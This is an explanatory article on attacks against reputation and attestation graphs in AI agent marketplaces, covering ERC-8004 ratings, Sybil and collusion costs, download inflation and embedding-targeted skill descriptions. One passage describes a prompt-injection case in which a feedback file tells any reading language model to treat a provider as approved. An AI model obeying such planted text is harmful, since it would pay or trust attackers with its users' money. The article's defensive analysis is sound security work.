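# Security of reputation and attestation graphs in agent marketplaces

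## How reputation and attestation graphs work in agent marketplaces

An agent marketplace combines a directory with a payment system so that AI agents can find other agents and buy services from them. An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results. Buyers and sellers have often never dealt with each other, so these markets rely on reputation, recorded in ratings, endorsements, payment histories and signed statements about past work. These records form a network called the reputation graph. Sellers with high standing in the graph get more business, which gives dishonest sellers a reason to falsify the records. Security work on reputation graphs examines how sellers do this and how buyers, auditors and marketplace operators can limit the damage.

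### One purchase

Suppose a small importer's accounting agent receives a scanned invoice in Korean that it cannot read. It searches a public directory and finds two providers, both unknown to the importer, that extract text for about two cents a page. The agent fetches their ratings and pays the provider with the higher average. According to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), agents increasingly buy this way, without human review of the seller.

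The importer's agent, the two providers and everyone who has rated them are the nodes of the graph. A link joins two nodes when one has paid the other, declared trust in it or made a signed statement about it, called an attestation. An attestation might be a rating or a report that a provider finished a task. The signature shows which cryptographic key issued the statement, but not whether the statement is true or who holds the key. The person or organisation that controls an identity is its principal, and one principal may control many identities without this being visible in the graph.

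The other two parts of the system are a store for the attestations, which can be a company's database or a public blockchain, and a scoring rule that turns them into a number. The relying party is whoever acts on that number, here the importer's agent.

The scoring rule can determine which provider the agent chooses. Suppose the first provider has ratings of 80, 85 and 90 from three firms the importer already trades with, and the second has forty ratings of 100 from addresses nobody recognises. A plain average gives the first provider 85 and the second 100, so the agent pays the second. A rule that counts only ratings from the importer's own trading partners gives the first provider 85 and leaves the second without a score. The plain average is a global score, which is the same for every relying party, while the other rule produces a personalised score, which depends on the relying party.

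*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) builds a graph from payments alone, without using opinions. It divides participants into buyers and providers, links each buyer to every provider it has paid, and in the main version weights each link by the amount paid over a recent period. A business that both buys and sells becomes two nodes. Repeat business is only a rough substitute for satisfaction, but the payment data already exist and nobody has to be persuaded to leave a review.

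### The protocols behind the purchase

Several standards make a purchase like this possible. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent calls a tool, such as a database or a search service. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google started, covers how agents discover each other, exchange messages, and track a task from request to completion. An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a small file at a fixed address on its website. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish such a card, 258 of which conform to version 1.0.0 of the specification.

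Payment can travel inside an ordinary web request by means of x402, which takes its name from a long-standing web status code:

1. The buying agent requests the service.
2. The server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay.
4. A facilitator, a service that handles settlement, submits the authorisation to a blockchain, and the money moves.

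Buyers usually pay in USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. A buyer only has to supply a signature, so no person needs to complete a checkout page. Ramji and colleagues collected 66,073,201 of these payments, made by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. Payments this small make some safeguards too expensive. For instance, a third-party evaluator with a one-dollar minimum fee would cost a hundred times the median payment.

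MCP and A2A specify how two parties communicate, and x402 specifies how one pays the other, but none of them gives a buyer a way to judge whether to trust the seller. ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and related blockchains, addresses that question. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries, each of which is a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain).

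The identity registry gives each agent a numbered, transferable token that points to a registration file listing the agent's services and web addresses. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no live deployment of the validation registry on the three blockchains studied up to 13 May 2026. *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) still listed it as in development in a copy from late November. Buyers who use ERC-8004 have therefore had little to rely on besides identities and client feedback.

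### One feedback record

If the importer's agent rates the provider it paid, the rating becomes a record with the fields below. The field names follow Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), and the split between storage locations follows Xiong and colleagues. The values are illustrative.

| Field | Example | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent number | 4127 | Contract storage |
| Client address | The importer's wallet | Contract storage |
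| Feedback index | 1, for this client's first rating of this agent | Contract storage |
| Value and decimals | 87 and 0, meaning 87 | Contract storage |
| Two tags | "starred" (a quality rating), "invoices" | Contract storage |
| Revocation flag | Not revoked | Contract storage |
| Endpoint | Web address of the rated service | Blockchain event log |
| Link to feedback file, and its hash | File address and digital fingerprint | Blockchain event log |
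| Task details and proof of payment | Description of the job, x402 transaction number | File outside the blockchain |

Other smart contracts can read contract storage directly. Only outside programs can read the event log, which is also permanent and public. The detailed evidence is in an optional file stored elsewhere. The file's hash lets a reader check that nobody has altered it since the client submitted the rating, but not whether its contents are true. Quicknode warns that if the file is on an ordinary website, the link can stop working while the record that cites it remains on the chain.

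The value field is a general-purpose number. To recover the intended figure, a reader divides the stored value by ten to the power of the decimals field, so an uptime of 99.77%, in an example from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, goes in as 9977 with two decimals. The tag tells the reader what the number measures. The contract itself keeps no official score for anybody. A caller names a set of reviewers and, if it wishes, a tag, and receives the mean of the matching records:

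score = (sum of value ÷ 10^decimals over the selected records) ÷ (number of selected records)

The sum excludes records that their authors have revoked, though these stay visible. Because the caller selects the reviewers, the relying party sets the scoring rule, or a website that calculates scores for it does. Quicknode, for example, runs an explorer that counts only values between 0 and 100 under approved tags and discounts feedback from wallets with little history. Another explorer could use the same records to rank the same agents differently.

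Under the current version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, anyone with a wallet may submit feedback on an agent, except the agent's registered owner and approved operators. An earlier version required the rated agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it, but included a warning that fake identities could inflate a reputation even with this step. The current version drops the requirement and leaves others to decide which reviewers deserve weight.

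### How many agents have registered

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents on 13 May 2026: 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain, 50,985 on Base and 32,343 on Ethereum. Zhang and colleagues reported more than 550,000 identities, citing the tracking site 8004scan as of 7 October. The dashboard ASPERN showed 941,317 registrations on 21 October, and the running counter on Lehmann's page showed 1,172,447 on 22 November.

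The two trackers' totals differ by almost 400,000 within a fortnight, probably because they cover different sets of blockchains. A growth rate calculated from all four totals would therefore mean little, but it seems safe to conclude that registrations have risen several-fold since May.

A registration also doesn't guarantee a working agent, since it costs a small network fee and may point to nothing. In the November count, 87,754 registrations (about 7.5%) led to a valid file that a program could retrieve. Xiong and colleagues also required the file to declare a service, and found that between 3% and 15% of registrations qualified, depending on the blockchain. Even a valid file may describe a service that is switched off. When ASPERN probed 2,579 agent hosts, 683 answered.

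Ratings are much scarcer than payments. The three blockchains held 155,300 feedback records in mid-May, while the x402 dataset contains 66 million payments. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover different periods and parties, but the scarcity of ratings helps explain why some designers prefer to compute reputation from payments.

### When one company holds the records

The importer could have made the same purchase in a marketplace that a single company runs. That marketplace would also have nodes, attestations, a scoring rule and a relying party, but the company would control who may write to the store and who may delete from it. The company can require identity documents before it opens an account, accept ratings only from buyers, and remove an account along with every rating it left. It can also see data that no public graph contains, such as login records and bank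 details.

A platform operator can misuse its control over ratings. Quicknode points out that an operator can add favourable reviews, suppress bad ones or delete a rating to please a valuable client, and that users have to trust that it does not. Quicknode sells blockchain services and has an interest in comparing platforms unfavourably with blockchains, but the point is sound. On a public chain, nobody can quietly remove a complaint, whether it is true or false, so each reader has to find and discount the false ones separately.

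Some arrangements fall in between. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes shared environments, where several organisations agree on common rules, from open environments with no governing authority. One of its examples is Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is building a registry that many institutions would run together. Its reputation signals would come from agents' reports about one another, so agents could inflate or skew them, and Reid and colleagues observe that no operator would be accountable for the resulting score. A curated list is more conservative. Ramji and colleagues grant that vetting keeps fake providers out, but the market then depends on one authority's judgement and on how many applications its staff can review.

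Most of the measurements in this field come from blockchains because anyone can download their records. Company marketplaces seldom open their records to outsiders. The same basic attacks apply to both, but attack costs measured on blockchains do not apply to company marketplaces, because creating a new identity on an open registry requires paying a network fee, while creating a new account on a company's platform requires getting past that company's checks.

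### Ways to falsify the graph

A Sybil identity is one of several identities that the same principal secretly controls. The name comes from John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which argued that such identities are very hard to rule out without a central authority. In the invoice example, the second provider's owner might have created forty wallets and used each to submit a rating of 100. The ban on rating one's own agent does not prevent this, because the contract compares wallet addresses and does not check who controls them.

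Collusive endorsement is praise that parties exchange after agreeing to raise each other's standing. For example, two text-extraction firms with different owners might pay each other to extract a page of text every week and leave a perfect rating each time. The firms and payments are real, and both firms would pass an identity check, so proof of identity alone cannot rid a reputation graph of collusive endorsements.

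A poisoned attestation meets the system's formal requirements but is false, misleading or harmful to whoever processes it. A client could pay for one page, give a valid rating, and attach a feedback file containing an instruction for any language model that reads it to treat the provider as already approved. An agent that feeds such files to its model may follow the instruction. *On-Chain Input Trust Boundaries for ERC-8004 Agents* (Merlini Ferrão, 2026), a proposal for a companion standard, argues that hostile text is worse when it is stored on the blockchain itself, because it is permanent and reaches every agent that reads the field. A website that compiles scores can filter the text out for its own users, but the original remains available to everyone else.

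### Why a score that releases money is a form of access control

Suppose the importer tells its agent to pay any provider with an average rating of 90 or more. That instruction is a permission rule, and the ratings determine which providers the agent may pay, so whoever can add ratings can give a provider access to the importer's money. The ratings are like the table in an office network that lists who may open which files. Administrators guard the right to edit that table as carefully as the files themselves, because anyone who can edit it can give themselves access.

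A reputation score lacks the scope that a permission normally has, so an agent cannot tell from a rating of 95 whether to risk two cents or two thousand dollars. Zhang and colleagues' central objection to paying based on a global score is that nothing in the score limits what a deceived buyer can lose. Developers have reached a similar view from practice. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a builder of OmniClaw, a payment tool for agents, describes using the registry to help establish who the seller is and a separate set of rules to decide whether to spend. The human owner controls these rules, which include spending limits and a list of permitted recipients, and the agent cannot bypass them.

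Reputation and attestation checks can be worthwhile even for two-cent purchases, because an agent may repeat a purchase thousands of times before anyone looks at the accounts, and many buyers may read the same score. A single forgery can therefore make money across all of those purchases. For one buyer paying one invoice, the checks are probably not worthwhile.

An administrator can lock the permission table so that only trusted staff may edit it, but a marketplace has to accept statements from strangers and then decide how much each one should count. If it took ratings only from people it already trusted, it would learn very little about new sellers.

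## Listing the attacks and what each costs

Before deciding how much a stranger's statement should count, a defender needs to know who would gain from falsifying it and how much the forgery would cost them. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a security analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, recommends a threat analysis of this kind before anyone designs or adopts a reputation system. For an agent marketplace, five questions cover most of the ground:

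1. What decision does the score control?
2. How much could a wrong decision cost?
3. Which records feed the score?
4. Who can write each of those records?
5. What does it cost to forge one?

The importer's agent pays any text-extraction provider with an average rating of at least 90. More is at stake in choosing a provider than the price of two cents a page suggests. The agent might send 5,000 pages, at a total price of $100, before anyone checks the accounts. The provider also reads every invoice, so a dishonest one could return a false bank account number for a supplier. If the agent then pays a $40,000 invoice into that account, the loss is two million times the price of the page.

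This decision also depends on records other than ratings. The agent considers only the providers that the directory's search returns, so the wording of listings and any popularity count in the search formula also matter. A defender listing who can write each record should account for less visible routes, such as administrators' tools, bulk imports from other sites and functions meant for internal use.

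An attack is worth carrying out when the expected gain exceeds the cost. A $5 forgery that wins a single two-cent sale loses money, but the same forgery brings in $20 if many buyers rely on the same score and it wins a thousand sales.

### What a forged record costs

Ramji and colleagues give a simple rule for payments, the only records their system uses. Let w be the amount of a payment and ε the network fee, including the cost of opening an account. A forged payment then costs the attacker:

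- ε, if the attacker also controls the recipient
- w + ε, if somebody else controls the recipient

The attacker cannot forge a payment from an honest buyer at any price.

If the fee is a tenth of a cent, a $100 payment between two of the attacker's own wallets costs only the fee, because the attacker still has the $100. The same payment to a genuine translation service costs $100 plus the fee. The rule assumes that anyone can open new accounts and move money between them for the fee alone, and that the attacker controls none of the providers that the honest buyer already pays.

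A score's security depends on how many records an attacker needs as well as the price of each. Ramji and colleagues therefore define attack cost as the least an attacker must spend, by adding accounts and payments, to lift its provider to a chosen rank in a particular buyer's list. They find that three obvious ways of ranking providers are all very cheap to manipulate.

Suppose an honest provider has 500 buyers. Forty of them also pay some provider that the importer uses, and those forty have spent $10,000 with the honest provider. The fee is again a tenth of a cent.

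If the directory ranks providers by their number of buyers, the attacker opens 501 wallets and has each one pay the attacker's own provider, for about 50 cents in fees. If the directory counts only buyers who share a provider with the importer, on the theory that similar customers make good guides, the attacker needs 41 wallets. Each makes a tiny payment to the shared provider and another to the attacker's provider, for about 8 cents in fees. If the directory ranks by how much those similar customers have spent, one wallet is enough. It makes a tiny payment to the shared provider and then pays the attacker's provider a little over $10,000, which the attacker keeps. The fees are a fifth of a cent. An attacker with only $100 could send it back and forth until the total passed $10,000, for about 20 cents in fees.

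In this example, the more refined rankings are cheaper to fool. Counting only similar customers means the attacker has fewer customers to outnumber, and adding up their spending includes money the attacker pays to itself. Ramji and colleagues avoid this in their own scores by limiting how much a provider can gain from payments that return to the attacker.

The same reasoning extends to other kinds of record.

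| Record | Who can write it | Cheapest forgery | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in an open registry | Any wallet except those of the agent's owner and approved operators | A new wallet submits a rating | Network fee |
| Download count | Anyone who can request the file | A script requests the file repeatedly | Computing time, close to nothing |
| Payment to the attacker's own provider | Any wallet with money in it | The attacker pays itself | Network fee |
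| Payment to an outside provider | Any wallet with money in it | The attacker buys something | Full price plus the fee |
| Endorsement from an unknown identity | Any identity | The attacker's second identity endorses its first | Cost of the second identity |
| Endorsement from a respected participant | That participant | The attacker offers money or praise in return | Whatever the endorser asks |

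These costs depend on circumstances that a defender should check. If an outside provider secretly returns the money, the attacker loses only the fee, just as it would when paying one of its own addresses. If the attacker needed an outsider's service anyway, paying for it adds no extra cost. An attacker cannot forge an honest buyer's payment, but it can earn one by selling good work at a low price, or steal the buyer's key and sign the payment itself.

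On a company's platform, the operator usually charges a commission instead of a flat network fee. At a 10% commission, the $10,000 of fake spending in the example would cost $1,000 instead of a fifth of a cent. Promotions can undo this protection. If the operator gives every new account $5 of free credit, the attacker can spend that credit on forged purchases.

### What attackers try to achieve

Many of the terms for these attacks come from 2000s research on auction sites and file-sharing networks. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, divides the attacks into five classes, and ENISA lists 15 threats. Most of these attacks serve one of six aims.

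The most common aim is self-promotion, in which an attacker raises its own standing to win business. The forty wallets that gave the second provider its perfect average are an example. A marketplace can demand proof of purchase before it accepts a rating, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that colluders can satisfy this by buying from each other. A group whose members trade with each other often then collects good ratings faster than honest sellers do. Researchers had already seen this pattern in the Maze file-sharing network.

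Slander lowers a competitor's standing. If the same forty wallets each gave the first provider a zero, its average would fall from 85 to about 6. A scoring rule that reacts strongly to bad ratings makes slander cheap, while one that reacts weakly lets a bad seller trade for longer. A marketplace could prevent slander by accepting only positive ratings, but honest buyers would then have no way to warn each other. ENISA also describes extortion, in which the attacker runs a campaign of bad ratings and asks for money to restore the victim's reputation.

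An attacker with a bad record can escape it by leaving and rejoining under a new name, which both surveys call whitewashing. This works best where scores count only complaints, because a newcomer then looks as good as a seller with years of honest work. Giving newcomers no trust at all removes the incentive to rejoin but penalises honest new sellers. ENISA mentions a compromise in which an existing member lends a newcomer part of its reputation and loses it if the newcomer misbehaves.

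An attacker whose package is removed can return in less than a day. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026), by the security company Snyk, describes a malicious package on ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for AI agents. The package had 7,743 downloads when Snyk identified it on 2 February 2026. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, and later that day Snyk found a working, renamed version from the same attacker.

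Some sellers build a good record and then use it to defraud someone. A seller might complete 500 two-cent jobs honestly, earning $10 and 500 good ratings, and then take $2,000 for a large job and deliver nothing. Every entry in the record is true, so it passes checks for forgery, and the seller made money while building it. ENISA suggests weighting each rating by the value of the transaction, or keeping separate scores for different categories of work. However, weighting gives sellers less reason to behave well in small transactions.

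An attacker can take over or buy an account that already has a reputation. ERC-8004 allows this because its identity tokens are transferable, so a buyer also acquires the ratings attached to the agent's number. The best figures on takeovers come from npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download shared code. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, researchers at the software company Databricks examined roughly 5,400 malicious packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Legitimate packages that attackers had taken over made up 7% of them but accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. Download exposure overstates the difference in harm, because a popular package has many automated downloads and not every download infects a machine. Even so, it seems clear that a defender who watches only for fake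 new accounts would miss the cases with the widest reach.

The last aim is to block the reputation system itself, for instance by flooding the server that calculates the scores. Hoffman and colleagues note that when automated programs have to decide quickly, this can be as useful to an attacker as changing a score. If the developer programmed the agent to keep buying when it cannot fetch a score, a provider with a bad reputation benefits while the server is down. If the agent is programmed to stop instead, the attacker can halt the importer's invoice processing.

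Attackers can also combine these methods. In the oscillation attack described by Hoffman and colleagues, a group splits into two teams. One team behaves well and vouches for the other, which cheats until its scores are too low to be useful. The teams then swap roles. Hoffman and colleagues' survey lists a complete defence against such coordinated attacks as an open problem.

Neither list includes text written to influence the program that reads it, such as a feedback file with instructions for a language model. In 2007, people read the reviews, and the programs that calculated scores used only the numbers.

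### Inflated downloads on ClawHub

ClawHub is a marketplace of packages, called skills, for an agent program named OpenClaw. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication. Users therefore rely on popularity. ClawHub displays each skill's download count and uses it to rank search results.

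In March 2026, researchers at the security company Silverfort tested how reliable that count was. Their report, *Hijacking trust*, explains that ClawHub's normal download route limited how many requests one user or internet address could make, and counted repeat downloads of a skill only once an hour. But the developers had also left public a function that raised the counter directly, without these limits. The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, with a hidden but harmless script that reported the user's name and network domain. They then sent requests for more than 20,000 downloads to the public function, and within minutes the skill was at the top of its category.

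Over the next six days, Silverfort's server recorded about 3,900 executions of the skill, from more than 50 cities and several public companies. ClawHub's developers fixed the function within 24 hours of the report.

The false count, the top ranking and the executions were all observed. The count plausibly caused the executions, but that is an inference. The test had no comparison skill with an ordinary count, so it cannot show how many people would have found the skill anyway. One installation can also produce many executions, so the number of affected users was probably well below 3,900.

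It is harder to tell how often real attackers inflate their counts. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, scanned 3,984 skills, almost all from ClawHub, and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. They had seen many malicious skills with significant download counts before removal and warn that such counts can be inflated, but did not measure how many were. The 7,743 downloads of the skill that Snyk reported could have come from victims, automated scanners or the attacker. The same uncertainty applies to larger figures, such as the 1.7 million installations that Li and colleagues cite for a campaign in July 2026.

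Forging records on ClawHub, a centrally run registry, was cheaper than it would be on a blockchain. At a fee of a tenth of a cent per record, 20,000 false records on a public chain would cost $20, while Silverfort's 20,000 requests cost practically nothing. A central operator can make forgery expensive, but only if its checks cover every way of changing the counter.

### Inflated downloads on npm

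The largest recorded case of download inflation is an npm operation that the security company JFrog tracked for six months and named Equation of Compromise. *Reputation Radar #12* (Reput.io Team, 2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The attackers published about two dozen packages that posed as mathematics and finance libraries, and set up throwaway GitHub projects that did nothing except reinstall the packages repeatedly. Together the packages showed more than 370 million downloads, almost none of them by real people. The attackers stole about €250,000 in cryptocurrency before the packages were removed from npm.

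Here the investigators observed both the inflated counts and the theft, but they did not establish that victims chose the packages because of the counts. The attackers had other ways to persuade victims, such as naming one package indexed-btree, which closely resembles the name of a genuine library, sorted-btree. That package ran its malicious code only when the victim's program called it, not during installation, which many security tools monitor.

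A small charge per download might have prevented much of this inflation. The attackers stole a quarter of a million euros, less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 370 million downloads they faked. At one cent per download, the inflation would have cost them €3.7 million, about fifteen times what they stole. They would presumably have faked far fewer downloads, and the packages would have looked less popular. A public code registry can hardly charge for downloads, but a marketplace whose buyers already pay for each request could count only paid requests, provided it also deals with sellers who pay for requests to their own services.

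Attackers can inflate a download count without a network of fake downloaders. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who uploaded 428 harmless versions of a package in two hours. Three days later, when the package had passed 30,000 downloads, they added a version with malicious code. In total they published 724 versions and drew around 50,000 downloads, or about 69 per version, largely from automated traffic. Much of that traffic probably came from legitimate services that fetch every new release, such as mirrors and security scanners. If so, blocking the attackers' own internet addresses would have made little difference.

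### Copied histories on GitHub

Developers on GitHub judge an unfamiliar project by its stars (which work like bookmarks or votes), forks (copies made by other users) and commits (dated records of changes to the code). It takes seconds to copy a commit history that appears to show years of work. Git also records whatever author and date the committer supplies.

*AgentBaiting* (2026), by the security company Island, reports about 7,600 malicious projects on GitHub. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools. The wider operation recorded more than 14 million downloads. *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub*, by an independent investigator, describes projects that stayed online for months, some for over a year, while their operators deleted and replaced a commit every few hours. The investigator suspects,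 but has not confirmed, that replacing commits helps the projects evade GitHub's automatic checks.

The 800 fake AI tools also appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. A registry that copies its listings from GitHub can therefore contain forged records that nobody submitted to it directly, so its threat model should include GitHub's users among the people who can write to it.

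In October 2026, Island reported on a different campaign, which used 88 GitHub projects. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) describes how the projects combined working features with invented development histories and automated forks, and delivered malware through the other packages they pulled in. This time the researchers also tested how AI systems presented one of the fakes, an integration for the online shop software Shopify. When they asked ChatGPT for the best options in a fresh session without logging in, it listed the malicious project among its top recommendations. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, also included the project.

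Island could not say which signal led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers had AI systems in mind. ChatGPT might have recommended the project for its description or working features even if it had no stars. The test still shows that a widely used assistant can recommend a forged project to a user who asked an ordinary question.

### Manipulating search through wording

An attacker can also raise a skill's search ranking by changing only the text of its listing. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) measured this with 100 popular ClawHub skills, 20 from each of five categories such as email and travel. Many registries convert each skill's description and the user's query into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the registry ranks skills by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

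One attack uses a program to add about 20 words or word fragments to a skill's instruction file, roughly 1% of its length, without changing the skill's code. The program tries many short additions and keeps those that bring the file's embedding closest to that of a query such as "email" or "tax". With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases, by 16% on average.

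Altered skills, each ranked against the 20 in its category, reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time. An unaltered popular skill would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about 15% of the time by chance, so the top-three result is stronger evidence that the attack works. The attack is much weaker when the attacker cannot query the embedding model the registry uses for ranking and has to tune the additions on a different one. Additions found by the same trial-and-error search then reached the top ten about 50% of the time and the top three 14% to 18% of the time, which is close to chance. A second method, which uses the substitute model's internal parameters to choose the words, did somewhat better, reaching the top ten 60% to 62% of the time and the top three 23% to 24% of the time.

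ClawHub's own ranking also considers popularity. Saha and colleagues reproduced its formula as:

search score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The logarithm makes each further download count for less. With natural logarithms, a skill's first 579 downloads, the average in the researchers' sample of ClawHub, add about 0.51 to its score, and the next 20,000 add only 0.29. A bonus of 0.51 is substantial because the meaning match is a similarity that cannot exceed 1. Designers often use a logarithm to stop the most popular items from dominating, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can get most of the benefit with a few hundred false downloads.

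Under this formula, altered skills with the average number of downloads beat the unaltered baseline in 74% of cases. The researchers also tested altered versions of the 50 newest skills, starting with no downloads. These won 94% of the time at launch and 40% an hour later, after the originals had collected some downloads. The tests used a copy of the ranking formula rather than the live registry, where other changes might help or hinder an attacker. The drop suggests that download counts hold back a newcomer that relies on wording alone, but they would not hold back an attacker who can also inflate the count.

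### How buying agents respond

The cases on ClawHub, npm and GitHub involve several persuasive signals at once, so they cannot show how a buying agent responds to any single signal. To find that out, a researcher has to change one feature of a listing while keeping the rest the same.

Saha and colleagues tested how a skill's description affects an agent's choice. They gave an agent a task and two skills that worked identically, one with its original description and the other with a description reworded to appeal to the agent. Across four models, the agents chose the reworded version in 77.6% of trials on average, when about half would be expected if the description made no difference. An attacker would first have to get its skill into the search results, so the two experiments measure separate steps of one attack. Multiplying their percentages would be misleading, though, because the tests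 used different sets of competitors.

This experiment provides no evidence about ratings or download counts. The closest evidence is a single trial in which Silverfort researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent chose their malicious skill, explaining that it had the highest score. That explanation is consistent with OpenClaw's code, which gives the agent a search score that includes the download count. But the skill also matched the request well, and a language model's account of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused it.

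An operator can run a better test on its own buying agent at little expense. It would show the agent two listings that are identical except that one has 100 downloads and the other 10,000, and randomly vary which appears first, because some agents may prefer the first item. Over 400 trials, an agent that ignores the count should pick the popular listing about 45% to 55% of the time. The operator can repeat the test with average ratings, numbers of buyers and endorsements to learn which records influence the agent most. If the agent picks the more popular listing in, say, 75% of trials, the operator can hide the count from the agent or protect the counter as carefully as it protects payments.

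## Auditing a live registry: what the ERC-8004 study measured

An operator that has tested how its agent reacts to ratings also needs to check whether the ratings are sound. Xiong and colleagues ran this check for ERC-8004 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three blockchains with the most registrations and feedback. They published their study in June 2026 and revised it in October. It is a useful model for an audit because the data are public and others could repeat each step.

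The researchers read every registration and feedback event from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026, downloaded the files those records link to, and collected x402 payments. They then set four conditions that a score has to meet before a buyer can rely on it:

1. The numbers in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few dishonest entries cannot move the average at will.
3. Each rating reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
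4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

The audit assumes an attacker who can create any number of wallets and is restricted only by the ban on owners and operators rating their own agents. It scores each agent by the plain average of all its ratings, which is the most trusting way to read the registry. The measured exposure therefore applies in full to buyers that count every rating. A buyer that averages only the ratings of three firms it already knows is much safer.

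### What the registries contained

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Registrations with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum and Base, many have no file at all. On BNB Smart Chain, 79% have a valid file, but hardly any of these files list a service a buyer could use. A single template describing a trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

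Reserving an identity before launching an agent is legitimate, so an auditor has to decide how long to wait before treating an empty registration as abandoned. A day or two seems enough, since 92% of the Ethereum agents that started empty and later added a file did so within one day. The researchers counted declared services without requiring them to respond, so some of those services may not work.

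OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate count, found a similar pattern on Ethereum. In registry data up to 9 June 2026, 95% of agents had no clients, and only 35 had more than four. Most feedback came from ordinary wallets, and registered agents rarely rated each other. Readers replied that agents may work together without leaving any trace on the blockchain, and OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees probably keep some activity from being recorded. The count covers only recorded dealings, which may be a small part of the total.

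### Mixed scales

Reviewers have used the registry's general-purpose value field to record different things. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100, of which 730 recorded an agent's revenue. Another 2,946 records there, tagged "trade", all have the value zero.

An average of such records can be misleading even without an attacker. A provider with quality ratings of 80 and 90 and a revenue record of 1,600 has an average of 590, so the importer's agent, which requires 90, would pay it. If the third record were a "trade" value of zero, the average would be about 57 and the importer's agent would reject the provider.

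Counting only one tag at a time removes this problem, but reviewers also disagree about what a tag means. The 19 records tagged "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100. Some reviewers evidently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale, so a 4 could be a very good rating or a terrible one. The "reachable" tag is meant to hold 1 for yes or 0 for no, but it contains values up to 65.

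An auditor can find most of these faults by listing the minimum, quartiles and maximum of each tag's values. If a tag mixes two scales, its values cannot be averaged safely.

### Moving an average

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants the mean to reach a target τ. The existing ratings add up to nm. If the attacker adds one rating x, the new mean is:

(nm + x) ÷ (n + 1)

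Setting this equal to τ and solving for x gives the rating the attacker needs:

x = (n + 1)τ − nm

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 needs one more rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 85, or 190, to raise its average to 90. The contract allows values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so this rating is valid, as is a large negative one. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Honest ratings offer no real protection because each one only slightly increases the size of the rating needed.

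The obvious repair is a ceiling. If no rating may exceed v, the attacker has to submit several ratings at the ceiling. With k of them, the mean becomes:

(nm + kv) ÷ (n + k)

This reaches τ when k(v − τ) is at least n(τ − m). The attacker therefore needs the following number of ratings, rounded up:

k = n(τ − m) ÷ (v − τ)

In the same example with a ceiling of 100, k is 20 × 5 ÷ 10 = 10 ratings. This number grows in proportion to the honest ratings, so a ceiling helps an agent with a long record, but few agents have one. With values capped at 100 and a threshold of 90, the median agent on each chain needed one more perfect rating to qualify, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed at most five. These figures cover only tags that appear to use a scale from 0 to 100.

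A ceiling protects less well against slander. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 95 falls below 90 after two ratings of zero, because zero is much further from the threshold than 100 is. A high threshold therefore makes honest sellers easy to disqualify.

### Medians

The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. It resists a single extreme value because it depends on how many ratings lie on each side of the middle, not how far away they are. Suppose twelve of the agent's 20 ratings are 79 and eight are 94, which gives the mean of 85. The median is 79, and it stays 79 after the attacker adds a rating of 190.

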